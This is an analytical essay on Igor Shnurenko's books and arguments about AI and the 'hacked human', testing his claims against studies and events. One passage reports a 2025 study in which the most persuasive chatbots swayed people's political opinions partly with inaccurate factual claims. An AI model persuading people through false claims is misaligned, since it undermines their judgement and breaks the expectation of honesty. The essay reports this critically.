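# Igor Shnurenko's warnings about artificial intelligence

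## Shnurenko's career, books and channels

Igor Anatolievich Shnurenko is a Russian writer and video commentator who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and digital systems are taking away people's ability to think and decide for themselves. He has made this case in popular books, in a philosophy journal, on YouTube and Telegram, and in interviews. His central idea is the "hacked human" (человек взломанный), a person who still feels in control while digital systems steer their mind. He attributes this steering to a "digital Leviathan", a combined system of people, companies and algorithms that he says already directs events.

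Shnurenko's warnings are interesting more for how he combines claims that are usually made separately than for any new data. The introduction to *Демонът отвътре* ("The Demon Within"; Shnurenko, 2022), the Bulgarian translation of a book first published in Russian, is dated September 2020 and shows this mixture. In it he writes that a person absorbed in online content has scattered attention and has stopped thinking critically, which psychologists can test. A few pages earlier he writes that the "brave new world" does not need so many people, and that the regulation of their number has already begun, gently for now. Experiments on attention can't support or refute this second claim, but a reader who recognises their own habits in the first may well accept both. This is a practical reason to test his claims one at a time.

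### The technology he writes about

AI is a loose label for software that does things people associate with thinking. For much of the twentieth century, it ran mainly on logical rules that programmers wrote. Most current systems instead use artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives good answers on example data. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, and even the developers often cannot explain why a trained network gave a particular answer. This is why such networks are called "black boxes", a phrase Shnurenko uses often.

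Shnurenko illustrates the change from logic to statistics with the example of predicting what will happen outside a window in the next second. A physicist would need many theories, from gravitation to quantum mechanics. The newer method is to record a great many videos of the view and have a supercomputer forecast the next second by statistical analysis. He means this as satire, and his imaginary technocrats conclude that the physics institutes can now close. The example is still a fair sketch of how learning from data differs from reasoning from theory.

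Shnurenko holds that strong AI, a machine with general intelligence equal to a human's, is impossible in principle. So the loss of human judgement he describes does not depend on anyone building one.

Digitalisation means moving public services, schooling, banking and records onto data systems and algorithms. Shnurenko's Russian examples in his 2020 introduction included contactless banking, face recognition and distance learning. The term covers far more than AI. It includes both a school register on a server and a camera network that identifies passers-by, but only the camera network needs a neural network.

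### Working life

The fullest public account of Shnurenko's career is *Igor Shnurenko*, a promotional author page from his Bulgarian publisher, Iztok-Zapad. The publisher credits him with founding technology media and with screenwriting, but names no outlet or film. It also says he published many English-language articles on cybernetics and the digital economy under the pseudonym Cyril Gilson. It lists conferences and seminars at three leading Moscow institutions: the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Higher School of Economics and Bauman University. It does not claim that he held a post at any of them, which would be a much stronger credential than speaking at a seminar.

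The labels given to Shnurenko should carry little weight. The publisher Iztok-Zapad calls him an independent expert on cybersecurity and a leading analyst of AI. On its sales page for his book *The Hacked Man. Homo fractus* (2023), it calls him an independent expert on AI, decentralisation and the philosophy of technology and mind, and does not mention cybersecurity. "Independent" appears in both descriptions and is probably the most informative word in either.

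One item on the publisher's list is easy to confirm. In *«Темная онтология» в историческом контексте «отрицания сознания»* ("Dark Ontology" in the Historical Context of the "Denial of Consciousness"), Shnurenko (2020) attacked philosophers who treat conscious experience as an illusion. The twenty-page paper appeared in «Философские науки» (*Russian Journal of Philosophical Sciences*), which classed it as original research. The journal lists his affiliation as the "TechnoScience" library in Moscow. The publisher, Iztok-Zapad, says the paper "sparked a broad debate", but this is unconfirmed.

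Shnurenko is a journalist and essayist who reads widely in philosophy and the history of science. Many good critics of technology have had no other background, but it does mean that the technical details in his books, including any figures, need checking. In the 2020 introduction, for example, he mocks the programmers and cognitive scientists who have studied a roundworm for decades and still cannot predict its next move, and he wrongly says its brain has 800 neurons. The roundworm that biologists have mapped in most detail, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has 302 neurons in its whole body in its usual form. The error does not weaken his point, since a smaller nervous system that scientists still cannot predict would support it even better.

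### The books

Nashe Zavtra published «Демон внутри» in Russian in 2021. Iztok-Zapad published the Bulgarian edition, Shnurenko's *The Demon Within* (2022), with the subtitle "Anatomy of Artificial Intelligence". Shnurenko says he wrote the text before the COVID-19 pandemic and added the introduction later. This matters for testing his technical claims, because the main text would then predate GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of mid-2020 that first showed a wide public how fluently a neural network could write.

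Much of the book is history. Its chapters run from the Jacquard loom, a nineteenth-century weaving machine that took its patterns from punched cards, through the Polish mathematicians who broke the German Enigma cipher, to Japan's failed attempt to lead in AI and the rivalry between China and the United States. Shnurenko complains in the introduction that people usually tell this story from the American and British side, and he sets out to restore the work of Germans, Russians, Poles and Finns to it. One section is billed as including an "exclusive interview" with Marian Rejewski, the chief Polish codebreaker. Rejewski died in 1980, so the interview must be either old or imagined.

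Another part of the book follows the physical supply chain: the mining of tantalum and other minerals, the assembly of components, the harvesting of data, and the "mechanical Turks", people who do small paid tasks behind services that look automatic. Shnurenko makes the same point in the introduction with three characters. AI is the hardware to a Chinese engineer who changes the cooling water in a server hall, the Alexa speaker in the corner to a housewife in Texas, and work in a cramped tin mine to a Congolese boy. The passage is one of his better ones because it ties an abstract word to particular people and doesn't rely on a hidden plan.

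Shnurenko's screenwriting background also shows elsewhere in the same introduction, where his own views are harder to determine. He presents three comic academics, Ivanov, Petrov and Sidorov. One believes that the CIA sent AI to Russia, as it had earlier sent cryptocurrency, and another denies that AI exists. Shnurenko then makes them vanish like the islanders in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, but adds that what they said deserves some thought, so he neither endorses nor rejects the CIA story. He makes it easy to mistake a character's views for his own, though a critic who quoted them as his would be unfair to him.

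Vladimir Ovchinsky, a former head of Interpol's Russian bureau, endorsed *The Demon Within* and suggests that it may be the first book in Russian on the subject to avoid both exuberant hopes and panicky fears. The historical chapters may earn that praise, but the introduction does not. On its first page Shnurenko writes that "smart things" will kill people in the next war, and a page later he refers to the "so-called" coronavirus pandemic. Still, at least in 2020, he was not asking readers to reject AI outright. He also writes that it is vital to learn how to use it for the good of all humanity and to raise people's creative and cognitive abilities.

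He wrote the sequel, «Человек взломанный», during the quarantine of 2020. The first book explains what AI is and where it came from, while the sequel deals with what AI does to society and human nature once it enters daily life. In it he also set out to describe the digital Leviathan, an entity with many of the features of a state. In September 2020 he was already working on a third book, about how science moved from deciphering the world to deciphering human beings.

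Shnurenko's emphasis seems to move from technology towards politics in «Убить Левиафана» (*To Kill Leviathan*, 2024). The Bulgarian publisher lists the first two books under future technology, the human brain and scientific theories, but lists this one under globalisation, modern history, geopolitics and "Behind the Scenes". Shop categories are weak evidence of a book's contents, but the title, which names an enemy to be killed, also suggests a political focus.

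Iztok-Zapad presents "The God Killer" as a continuation of Shnurenko's research into transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. It also mentions "The Tower Manager", a dystopian novel about closed technological hierarchies and digital totalitarianism.

In his most recent book, *Архипелагът Епстийн* ("The Epstein Archipelago"), Shnurenko (2026) turns to a new subject, Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The book draws on the case files that the US Department of Justice released on 30 January 2026, under a law President Trump signed in November 2025. Shnurenko describes Epstein's properties as a few islands in a worldwide archipelago of closed territories, whose owners have suspended law and ordinary morality. The title echoes Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*.

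The release of the files is a matter of public record, but the worldwide archipelago is Shnurenko's own construction. He gets from one to the other in the introduction, where he grants that much in the case is still unclear and, in the same sentence, declares it already certain that the crimes were more horrifying in scale than the published descriptions. The new subject partly continues his earlier work, because he describes Epstein's network with vocabulary he developed for the effects of algorithms. He calls the network a "swarm", and in 2020 he used "swarm consciousness" for whatever replaces the lost personality of the hacked human.

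Rayko Popov translated all four of the books that Iztok-Zapad sells:

| Russian title | English title | Bulgarian edition |
|---|---|---|
| «Демон внутри» (Nashe Zavtra, 2021) | *The Demon Within* | 10 November 2022, 432 pages |
| «Человек взломанный» | *The Hacked Man. Homo fractus* | 23 March 2023, 400 pages |
| «Убить Левиафана» | *To Kill Leviathan* | 15 February 2024, 416 pages |
| «Архипелаг Эпштейн» | *The Epstein Archipelago* | 2026 |

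Shnurenko wrote the last of these specially for the Bulgarian publisher, which suggests that he has found a steady readership in Bulgaria. The first three belong to the publisher's "Katechon" collection, named after a New Testament term for the power that holds back the Antichrist. *The Demon Within* is number 21 in the series, which also includes academic history by Immanuel Wallerstein and William McNeill and a book by the Russian nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin. Another title, Edward Griffin's *The Creature from Jekyll Island*, presents the US Federal Reserve as the work of a bankers' conspiracy. Authors don't choose the other books in a series, but the selection suggests that the publisher sees Shnurenko's books as suited to readers who want broad explanations of who holds power and will accept them from either university historians or conspiracy writers.

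### AntiTuring, Telegram and the 2022 interview

Shnurenko speaks online through the YouTube channel «АнтиТьюринг» and the Telegram channel «Земля свободных» ("Land of the Free"). Iztok-Zapad says he contributes regularly to "major analytical platforms", which it doesn't name, and calls him a "globally influential lecturer", which reads like marketing.

The name AntiTuring refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. In 1936 Turing described a simple imaginary machine that could carry out any step-by-step calculation. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. The game tests the machine's behaviour, not whether it understands or experiences anything.

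Shnurenko had already used the channel's name in «Демон внутри», where "Anti-Turing" is the heading of a section in the chapter on the early history of computing. It follows a section called "The Loneliness of the Long-Distance Runner", very likely a nod to Turing, who ran marathons. A later section covers the Chinese room, the best-known philosophical objection to Turing's test. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle asked his readers to imagine a person who knows no Chinese, sits in a closed room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook for matching symbols. Searle argued that the person could give perfect answers without understanding any of them. Given this section and Shnurenko's belief that strong AI is impossible, the channel's name most likely means that he rejects the idea that a machine should count as a mind because it talks like a person.

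Shnurenko laid out his position at length in an interview from March 2022, which A. G. Gorbacheva recorded and the almanac «Человек.RU» published. The interview is a better basis for examining his argument than videos and posts, which respond to the day's news and rarely define their terms. It also has a fixed date and text. A grant from the Russian Science Foundation, a state body that funds research, supported the work, but this does not imply approval of what Shnurenko says in it.

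He gave the interview about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made conversation with a neural network an everyday experience. His statements in the interview about what machines can and cannot do are therefore forecasts as well as opinions, and several have since been tested.

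## How he says people lose control, and what he thinks machines can do

In the 2022 interview, Shnurenko describes the loss of human control as a series of changes in people, none of which requires a clever machine. He says people start out alienated from themselves. Phones and social networks then take over their attention and emotions, and virtual worlds replace people's shared mental life. Finally, people come to see themselves as computers and welcome the loss of choice. He draws on sources as different as Marx, Jung and Facebook's own experiments, and the evidence for these steps is very uneven.

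### How a person becomes "hacked"

Shnurenko starts from Karl Marx, who argued in manuscripts of 1844 that factory workers become strangers to themselves because someone else owns what they make and directs how they make it. Shnurenko thinks people were already in this condition before smartphones. This makes his account less naive than a plain complaint about screens, but it also limits what any remedy aimed at technology could achieve, since taking away the phone would not cure a problem that existed before it.

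The second step is the most familiar. A social network funded by advertising needs people to keep looking, so its software predicts which posts each user will react to and shows those first. Each reaction then becomes data for the next prediction. Iztok-Zapad describes *The Hacked Man* as an account of how technology turns individuals into "predictable elements of a global network". But people can be predictable without being controlled. A shop, for example, can predict that a customer will buy milk on Friday without causing the purchase. To show control, Shnurenko needs evidence that changing what people see changes what they feel or do.

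For the third step he turns to Carl Jung, the Swiss psychiatrist who held that all people share a "collective unconscious", a layer of the mind containing inherited patterns such as the mother and the trickster. Shnurenko says that networks and devices are building an artificial replacement for it, which he calls the synthetic unconscious. This is the weakest step in his argument. If the shared patterns are inherited, as Jung thought, a headset can't replace them within a generation. If Shnurenko instead means the shared stories and images that people absorb without noticing, technology can certainly change those, but cinema and television did too, and he would need to say what is new.

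The virtual worlds have also done worse than many people expected when he gave the interview, five months after Facebook renamed itself Meta and bet on them. Meta's virtual-reality division lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025, and most people still get their shared images from ordinary screens.

Shnurenko describes the last step, in which people come to see themselves as machines, most fully in his 2020 philosophy paper. He writes that "technocrats" reduce free will to the freedom to choose between options. A machine-learning system already chooses between algorithms, so by this standard a robot has about as much free will as a person. He also writes that human life is becoming algorithmic, and that the person and the robot look alike in what he calls the "existential supermarket". He concludes that equating robots with people also means equating people with robots.

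The conclusion follows only if the technocrats claim that robots and people are the same in every respect. Someone can say that both can choose from a menu and still think there is more to a person than that. Shnurenko says technocrats are less and less afraid to claim in public that today's robots have roughly human free will, but he cites nobody who holds this view. Many philosophers who think free will is compatible with a fully physical world say it requires much more than choice. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for example, argued in 1971 that a person also has wishes about their own wishes, as when an addict wants not to want the drug.

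He is more convincing when he explains why an administrator might prefer the robot. A robot pursues a set goal, whereas a person has moods. Borrowing from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Shnurenko describes a mood as an attitude towards the world as a whole. Nobody can calculate where a mood will lead, so nobody can fully control the person who has it. He compares the technocrats' "calculation of the future" to a scene in Mikhail Bulgakov's novel *The Master and Margarita*, in which the devil, Woland, mocks a literary official who is sure of his plans for the evening. Woland also correctly predicts that the man will be beheaded, so the scene is an odd choice for showing that nobody can predict people. Shnurenko's contrast between robots and people fits a factory robot better than a modern neural network, which is hard to predict for reasons he himself gives when he calls such networks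 black boxes.

Shnurenko calls the person left at the end of this process the hacked human. He does not use this name in the 2020 paper, but he describes something similar there, in which the body stays where it was while people erase themselves by denying their own consciousness, until only an "unconscious shell" is left. In his books and the interview, he adds that the hacked person still feels in control.

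This addition makes the idea hard to test. If feeling free is a symptom of being hacked, people can't show they are free by saying so, and a critic who denies being hacked looks like another case. Researchers can get around this by ignoring how free people feel and comparing how they act when a system is used to influence them with how they act when it isn't.

### Facebook's experiment and later tests

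Shnurenko points to this kind of evidence when he cites Facebook's experiments on emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock (2014) reported the main one in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. For a week in January 2012, they altered the News Feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. Software classed a friend's post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Some users saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Each of these posts had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out of the feed, depending on the user. Comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts, more than 3 million in all.

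| Change to the feed | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | down 0.1 percentage points | up 0.04 points |
| Fewer negative posts | up 0.06 points | down 0.07 points |

The effect was real but extremely small. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word in every thousand words. The largest standardised effect was 0.02, which means the averages of the two groups differed by a fiftieth of the normal spread between individuals. By comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by well over the normal spread in height. The experiment also measured words, which are an imperfect guide to feelings. Someone who has just read a friend's bad news may hold back a cheerful post out of tact.

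Even so, the study supports Shnurenko on an important point, that a company can slightly shift a population's mood without anyone noticing. The users did not know that Facebook was altering their feeds for research, and there is no sign that they noticed. The journal later published an editorial expression of concern about the lack of consent. Kramer and colleagues also argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, since the effect they found would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. This is a good reason for outside oversight of such companies, but a slight shift in mood is much less than control of a person's emotions.

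Chatbots have a much larger effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discuss politics with AI, covering 19 language models and 707 issues in all. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A conversation moved opinion by about 9 points on average across the conditions tested. In follow-up tests, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

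The way the models persuaded people fits Shnurenko's account less well. If machines "hack" people, their success should depend on knowledge of the individual. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the conversation to the person added less than one point on average. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and these claims tended to be less accurate. People changed their minds largely because the machine gave them reasons, some of them false. That is a serious danger, but it works through people's judgement, so accurate information and fact-checking should help against it, though they would do little against a machine that could bypass judgement.

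*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and colleagues, also offers some evidence on whether people welcome the loss of choice. The researchers paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users gained about an hour a day and reported being slightly happier, though they knew less about the news. When the payments stopped, many kept using Facebook less than before. This suggests that habit had a stronger hold on them than they realised, which is close to what Shnurenko says. But a month's break was enough to change the habit, which would be surprising if only a shell of the person were left.

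### What the digital Leviathan could be

Shnurenko took the name Leviathan from a long tradition. In 1651 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes used it for the state, which he described as an "artificial man" made up of its subjects. When Shnurenko says that a digital Leviathan already directs events, he could mean several very different things.

If the Leviathan is literally an agent, it has its own goals, which nobody inside it chose. Shnurenko would then have to explain how a mind, or something like one, can arise from parts that lack it. Philosophers call this idea emergence, and he attacks it in the 2020 paper. He says it spares scientists the trouble of explaining consciousness, and he ridicules the implication that if consciousness can arise by chance from complex biology, a "superconsciousness" can arise from a system built out of many minds. It is hard to see how he could reject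 that step in his opponents' work and rely on it for his own Leviathan.

One possible defence for Shnurenko is Christian List and Philip Pettit's argument in *Group Agency* (2011) that organisations can, without being conscious, have beliefs and goals that differ from those of their members. Suppose a three-person committee votes separately on whether a plan is safe and whether it is affordable. Two members can vote yes on each question even if only one thinks the plan is both, so the committee ends up committed to a plan that most of its members would reject. But List and Pettit's groups have a procedure for reaching decisions, such as a board or a vote. Shnurenko would have to say what the procedure is for a mixture of banks, platforms and software that often compete with one another.

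Reading the Leviathan as a metaphor avoids these problems, but then the Leviathan can't direct events or be held responsible for anything. The metaphor can still describe how it feels to deal with systems that nobody seems to run.

The most defensible reading of "Leviathan" is as a name for institutions and the pressures they put on one another. This reading also fits a neglected passage in the 2020 paper, where Shnurenko writes that the technocratic elite's power over history makes the elite itself unfree. Its members must follow their own plan, and those who resist become enemies. Markets and bureaucracies often work like this. A bank manager who refuses to automate may lose the job to someone who will. On this reading, though, Shnurenko has to name organisations and show what they decided, and evidence about those decisions could prove him wrong.

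Some Russian specialists prefer to blame individuals. At an April 2026 seminar on military AI co-hosted by PIR Center (2026), the security researcher Vadim Kozyulin called AI "merely a tool" and said that only humans bear responsibility for the killing done with it. His view is a useful response to talk of a Leviathan, which can excuse everyone involved. It is less helpful when hundreds of people each contributed a small part and none of them chose the result, and these are the cases where Shnurenko's idea is most useful.

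### Strong AI and common sense

Unlike researchers who fear that a superintelligent system will escape human control, Shnurenko believes strong AI is impossible. Iztok-Zapad, the publisher of *The Demon Within*, blurs this difference when it says the book raises the danger of "losing control over autonomous systems". But in the 2020 paper, Shnurenko attributes the prediction that a "supermind" will rule humanity to transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil, and treats it as an article of their faith.

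One example in the paper suggests why Shnurenko thinks strong AI is impossible, though the paper contains no direct proof. In 1925 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knows all the theory of chemical compounds. In Shnurenko's retelling, the archangel is still shocked when he smells something foul. Shnurenko uses the example to defend the reality of conscious experience. Applied to machines, it suggests that no amount of calculation can produce conscious experience.

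Even if that is right, the archangel would still be an excellent chemist. The example concerns what a mind can feel. It leaves open what a machine can do, which determines most of the practical consequences of AI. In his argument, Shnurenko usually uses "strong AI" to mean a machine that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, and in that sense the evidence since 2022 has gone heavily against him. If the term instead means a machine with inner experience, no test of ability can settle whether he is right.

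The clearest case is mathematics, the archangel's own subject. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. By late 2026 AI had solved famous problems that professional mathematicians had left open. Shnurenko could reply, with Searle's Chinese room in mind, that a system can find a proof without understanding it. That is the easiest version of his position to defend today, but it is a claim about whether machines understand, and no longer about what they can't do.

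Shnurenko also said in 2022 that machines lack common sense, the everyday knowledge that tells a person that "it" means the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a well-known test made up of such sentences, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Vid Kocijan and colleagues write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that language models were scoring above 90 per cent by 2019. But they did not think the models had acquired common sense, so Shnurenko's opinion was respectable in 2022.

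Two years later, his judgement that machines lack common sense still had some support. In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Marianna Nezhurina, Lucia Cipolina-Kun, Mehdi Cherti and colleagues told leading language models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus Alice herself, yet most models usually got it wrong, and the few that often got it right could fail when only the numbers changed. Models have improved greatly since then, so his judgement now applies more to their occasional lapses than to their reasoning in general.

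### Self-driving cars and weapons

Shnurenko was right at the time that self-driving cars needed sheltered conditions. The American company Waymo was then offering the public driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where the roads are wide and the weather is dry. By the end of 2025 it was also carrying paying passengers without a driver on the busy streets of San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, which are not sheltered in the ordinary sense. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same areas and found that the driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury.

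Waymo's cars still work in partly sheltered conditions. They drive inside areas the company has mapped in detail, and they can request advice from remote staff when a situation is unclear. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across part of San Francisco, and some of the cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Human drivers mostly managed to get through. So Shnurenko was right about the kind of weakness these cars have, but he seems to have underestimated how much they could do despite it.

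His forecast that weapons would advance first is sensible, because a robotaxi has to be safe on nearly every trip, while an army may accept a cheap drone that often misses. There was already a disputed precedent when he gave the interview. A United Nations panel had reported in 2021 that forces in Libya used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The war in Ukraine then gave both sides a strong reason to make drones more autonomous, because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) reports that drones able to steer themselves over the final stretch hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, against 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control.

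In most such drones, a person still picks the target and the software only completes the approach. This is a real advance, and Shnurenko deserves credit for expecting it, but the largest gains after 2022 came in conversation, programming and mathematics rather than weapons. Those kinds of work had seemed to depend most on human thought.

Shnurenko's firmly dated judgements on what machines can do predate ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether it and later models changed his mind. He could accept every result described here and still deny that machines have experiences, so praising a chatbot's abilities would not mean he had changed his view. He would have changed it if he conceded that a machine can match human intelligence without being conscious. Even then, his main warning would still apply, because people can hand over their decisions to a system whether or not it understands them, and they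 have more reason to do so as systems become more capable.

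## Who he says drives the process, and the philosophy he blames

Shnurenko gives two explanations of why AI develops as it does. The first is money and power; he says financiers decide what scientists study. The second is a philosophy that treats people as machines, which he says the builders of AI share. The first explanation is easier to check because there are records of who owns companies.

### Financiers and the citation databases

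In the 2022 interview, Shnurenko says that financiers steer science through Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that record which research papers cite which others. Universities and ministries use citation counts to judge researchers, so whoever chooses the journals in a database has some power over their careers. Shnurenko names the American investment firms BlackRock and Vanguard as influential investors.

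Web of Science belongs to Clarivate, and Scopus to Elsevier, which is part of the British company RELX. When Shnurenko gave the interview, Clarivate and RELX were publicly traded, and BlackRock and Vanguard funds held shares in both. The earlier history of Web of Science supports his argument better. Two private-equity firms, Onex and Baring Private Equity Asia, bought the business that included the database in 2016 and owned it outright until they took it public in 2019.

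BlackRock and Vanguard, by contrast, manage other people's savings, with much of the money in index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list. A stake in RELX is therefore weak evidence of any interest in science, since the same funds also own shares in supermarkets and oil companies. But the firms usually cast the votes that come with the shares. Jan Fichtner, Eelke Heemskerk and Javier Garcia-Bernardo found in 2017 that BlackRock, Vanguard and a third firm, State Street, were together the largest shareholder in 88 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500.

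Economists disagree about what this power does. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that shared ownership of American airlines raised fares by 3 to 7 per cent, but later researchers disputed the finding. *The Role of Financial Holdings* traces BlackRock's growing influence on the monetary and financial system since 2008. Neither study concerns research. The funds can't outvote the founders at two of the largest AI developers, because Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google's parent Alphabet, hold special shares that give them most of the votes.

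The investors also do not make the day-to-day decisions about journals. Clarivate says that its Institute for Scientific Information maintains the editorial standards behind Web of Science, and Elsevier takes advice on Scopus from a board of academics. Part ownership of the companies that own these databases is not enough to show a common plan. For that, Shnurenko would need a case in which an investor had a journal added or removed, or had a field of research promoted or demoted.

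The core of his claim, that these databases influence what scientists do, is plausible. Clarivate now offers an AI tool to help research offices make decisions about funding and strategy, as UkrINTEI's *Clarivate запускає дослідницьку аналітику Web of Science* ("Clarivate Launches Web of Science Research Analytics") reports. But in one of the clearest cases, the government of Shnurenko's own country, Russia, used a database to steer scientists. In May 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered that Russian papers make up 2.44 per cent of those in Web of Science by 2015, and universities began rewarding staff for publishing in the right journals. In March 2022, the month of the interview, Clarivate left Russia and the government suspended its publication targets.

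AI is also a poor example of the mechanism. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences and as free preprints, which citation databases have traditionally covered less well than journals. Google employees wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it this way. Google's money shaped that work directly, through salaries and computers. If Shnurenko said that a few rich companies choose the direction of AI, he would have good evidence, and his argument wouldn't depend on the databases.

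### Bryant's "dark ontology"

Shnurenko's second explanation is the subject of his 2020 paper. He takes as his main example Levi Bryant, an American philosopher who in May 2013 posted a list of "axioms for a dark ontology" on his blog. Ontology is the study of what exists. Bryant's is "dark" because it describes a universe with no purpose and no meaning beyond what living things give it. The main theses that Shnurenko discusses are these:

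| Thesis | What Bryant claims | What Shnurenko objects to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | Existence has no plan, and nothing has a supernatural cause | "Supernatural" comes to cover any explanation that does not reduce to physics |
| 10 | Everything has a physical basis, and there is no magic | Physicalists can dismiss every rival theory as magic |
| 19 | The worst abuses in history come from faith in a historical goal or an afterlife | This is a moral judgement, which the system has no room for |
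| 21 | Humans are a special kind of animal but not the summit of existence | It clears the way for belief in a "superconsciousness" above people |
| 22 | Human thought has biological roots | It leaves consciousness unexplained |

None of these theses denies consciousness. The claim that thought has biological roots is about where thought comes from, and in thesis 19, in Shnurenko's translation, Bryant complains that people lose the inevitability of death from their "consciousness". Bryant's earlier book *The Democracy of Objects* opens with a passage from the philosopher Samuel Alexander, who ranked minds as the most gifted members known to us in a democracy of things. Shnurenko reports the book's first principle, that no entity has priority over others as their foundation. A philosopher who holds this can't easily dismiss minds on the grounds that only atoms are real.

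The axioms were also a strange choice of manifesto for a global elite. Shnurenko calls them fashionable among technocrats and says that machine learning and AI researchers noticed them, but he cites nobody who did. He places Bryant at the University of Texas at Austin, but according to *Levi Bryant*, an author profile on the bookselling site AbeBooks, Bryant teaches at Collin College, a community college near Dallas. Shnurenko writes that Bryant answered a "demand" from the technocratic elite, but he offers no evidence that anyone in that elite commissioned, funded or read the axioms.

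Shnurenko's complaint that Bryant declares things without arguing for them is better founded. He compares Bryant's list with Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, a short book of numbered statements, and finds Bryant the worse stylist. Seamus O'Neill, who shares Bryant's wish to free philosophy from its fixation on humans, similarly says that in another essay Bryant warns readers off the idea of a natural hierarchy without giving any argument against it.

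Shnurenko's objection to thesis 19 is probably his best. If nothing in the universe has meaning, it is unclear on what grounds Bryant can call anything an abuse. Bryant and the philosopher Matthew Segall had a version of this dispute the day after Bryant posted the axioms. In Footnotes2Plato's *Reflections on nihilism as a belief system* (2013), Segall asked how Bryant could step outside human storytelling to announce that the universe is meaningless. Bryant replied that people can recognise their own illusions. He gave the example that when he goes without nicotine, other people seem to him to be behaving badly, but he knows the fault is in his own head. He added that science has methods for correcting such errors, and that its predictions work.

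That answers Segall on whether Bryant can know there is no cosmic purpose, but it doesn't establish what people should condemn. Bryant could add that cruelty is bad for those who suffer it, whatever the universe is like. The exchange also shows that he was worried about religion in politics. He described a friend who ignored climate change because she believed she already knew how the world would end.

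### The "deniers" and their best reply

Shnurenko places Bryant at the end of a line of "deniers of consciousness". He takes the label from the British philosopher Galen Strawson, who names Brian Farrell, Paul Feyerabend, Richard Rorty, Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland. Shnurenko grants that hardly any of them would accept the label. He says this is because they don't follow their thoughts to the end and some like to shock. Some had a more ordinary reason to reject it. Churchland, for example, thought that sensations were real and were states of the brain, although he argued that science might abandon the everyday notion of a belief.

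Shnurenko also blames the French thinkers Michel Foucault, Gilles Deleuze and Jacques Derrida, who he says cleared people off the board for the technocrats' next game. His main evidence is Foucault's remark that "man" is a recent invention and will disappear. Foucault meant the concept of the human being as an object of scientific study, which he thought was less than two centuries old. He wasn't predicting or welcoming the disappearance of people.

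Shnurenko collects thought experiments against the deniers. John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that a child who saw only black and white would have no idea of scarlet. In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room, and asked whether she would learn something when she first saw a red tomato. The physicist Arthur Eddington asked what a person with no sense of humour could know about jokes. These examples seriously challenge the view that physics describes everything, but they don't settle the matter. Jackson himself later decided that the Mary example does not refute physicalism.

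The contradiction that Shnurenko presses hardest is a form of the liar paradox. If experience is an illusion, he says, then the experience of it as an illusion is also an illusion, and the denier is in the position of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars. (Epimenides is not actually trapped. His statement can simply be false, provided that some other Cretan is honest.)

Keith Frankish, a British philosopher who defends the view that consciousness is an illusion, gave the best reply in 2016. He accepts that people see red, feel pain and have inner lives, but denies that these states have the special private quality they seem to have when people look inward, which no physical description could capture. On his account, the brain monitors its own activity and misrepresents it in a simplified form, and the person then judges that the quality is there. People can make this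 judgement even if the quality doesn't exist, just as someone can be sure there is a ghost in the attic when there isn't one. So the illusion is a mistaken representation, and it doesn't involve the second experience that Shnurenko's paradox requires.

Shnurenko does not answer this. His paradox assumes that an illusion must itself be a conscious experience, which Frankish rejects. Shnurenko could have made a stronger argument from John Searle, whose Chinese room he already used. Searle argues that with consciousness the appearance is the reality, so if I seem to be in pain, I am in pain. Many philosophers find that convincing. Frankish admits that illusionists still have to explain how the brain produces such a powerful illusion.

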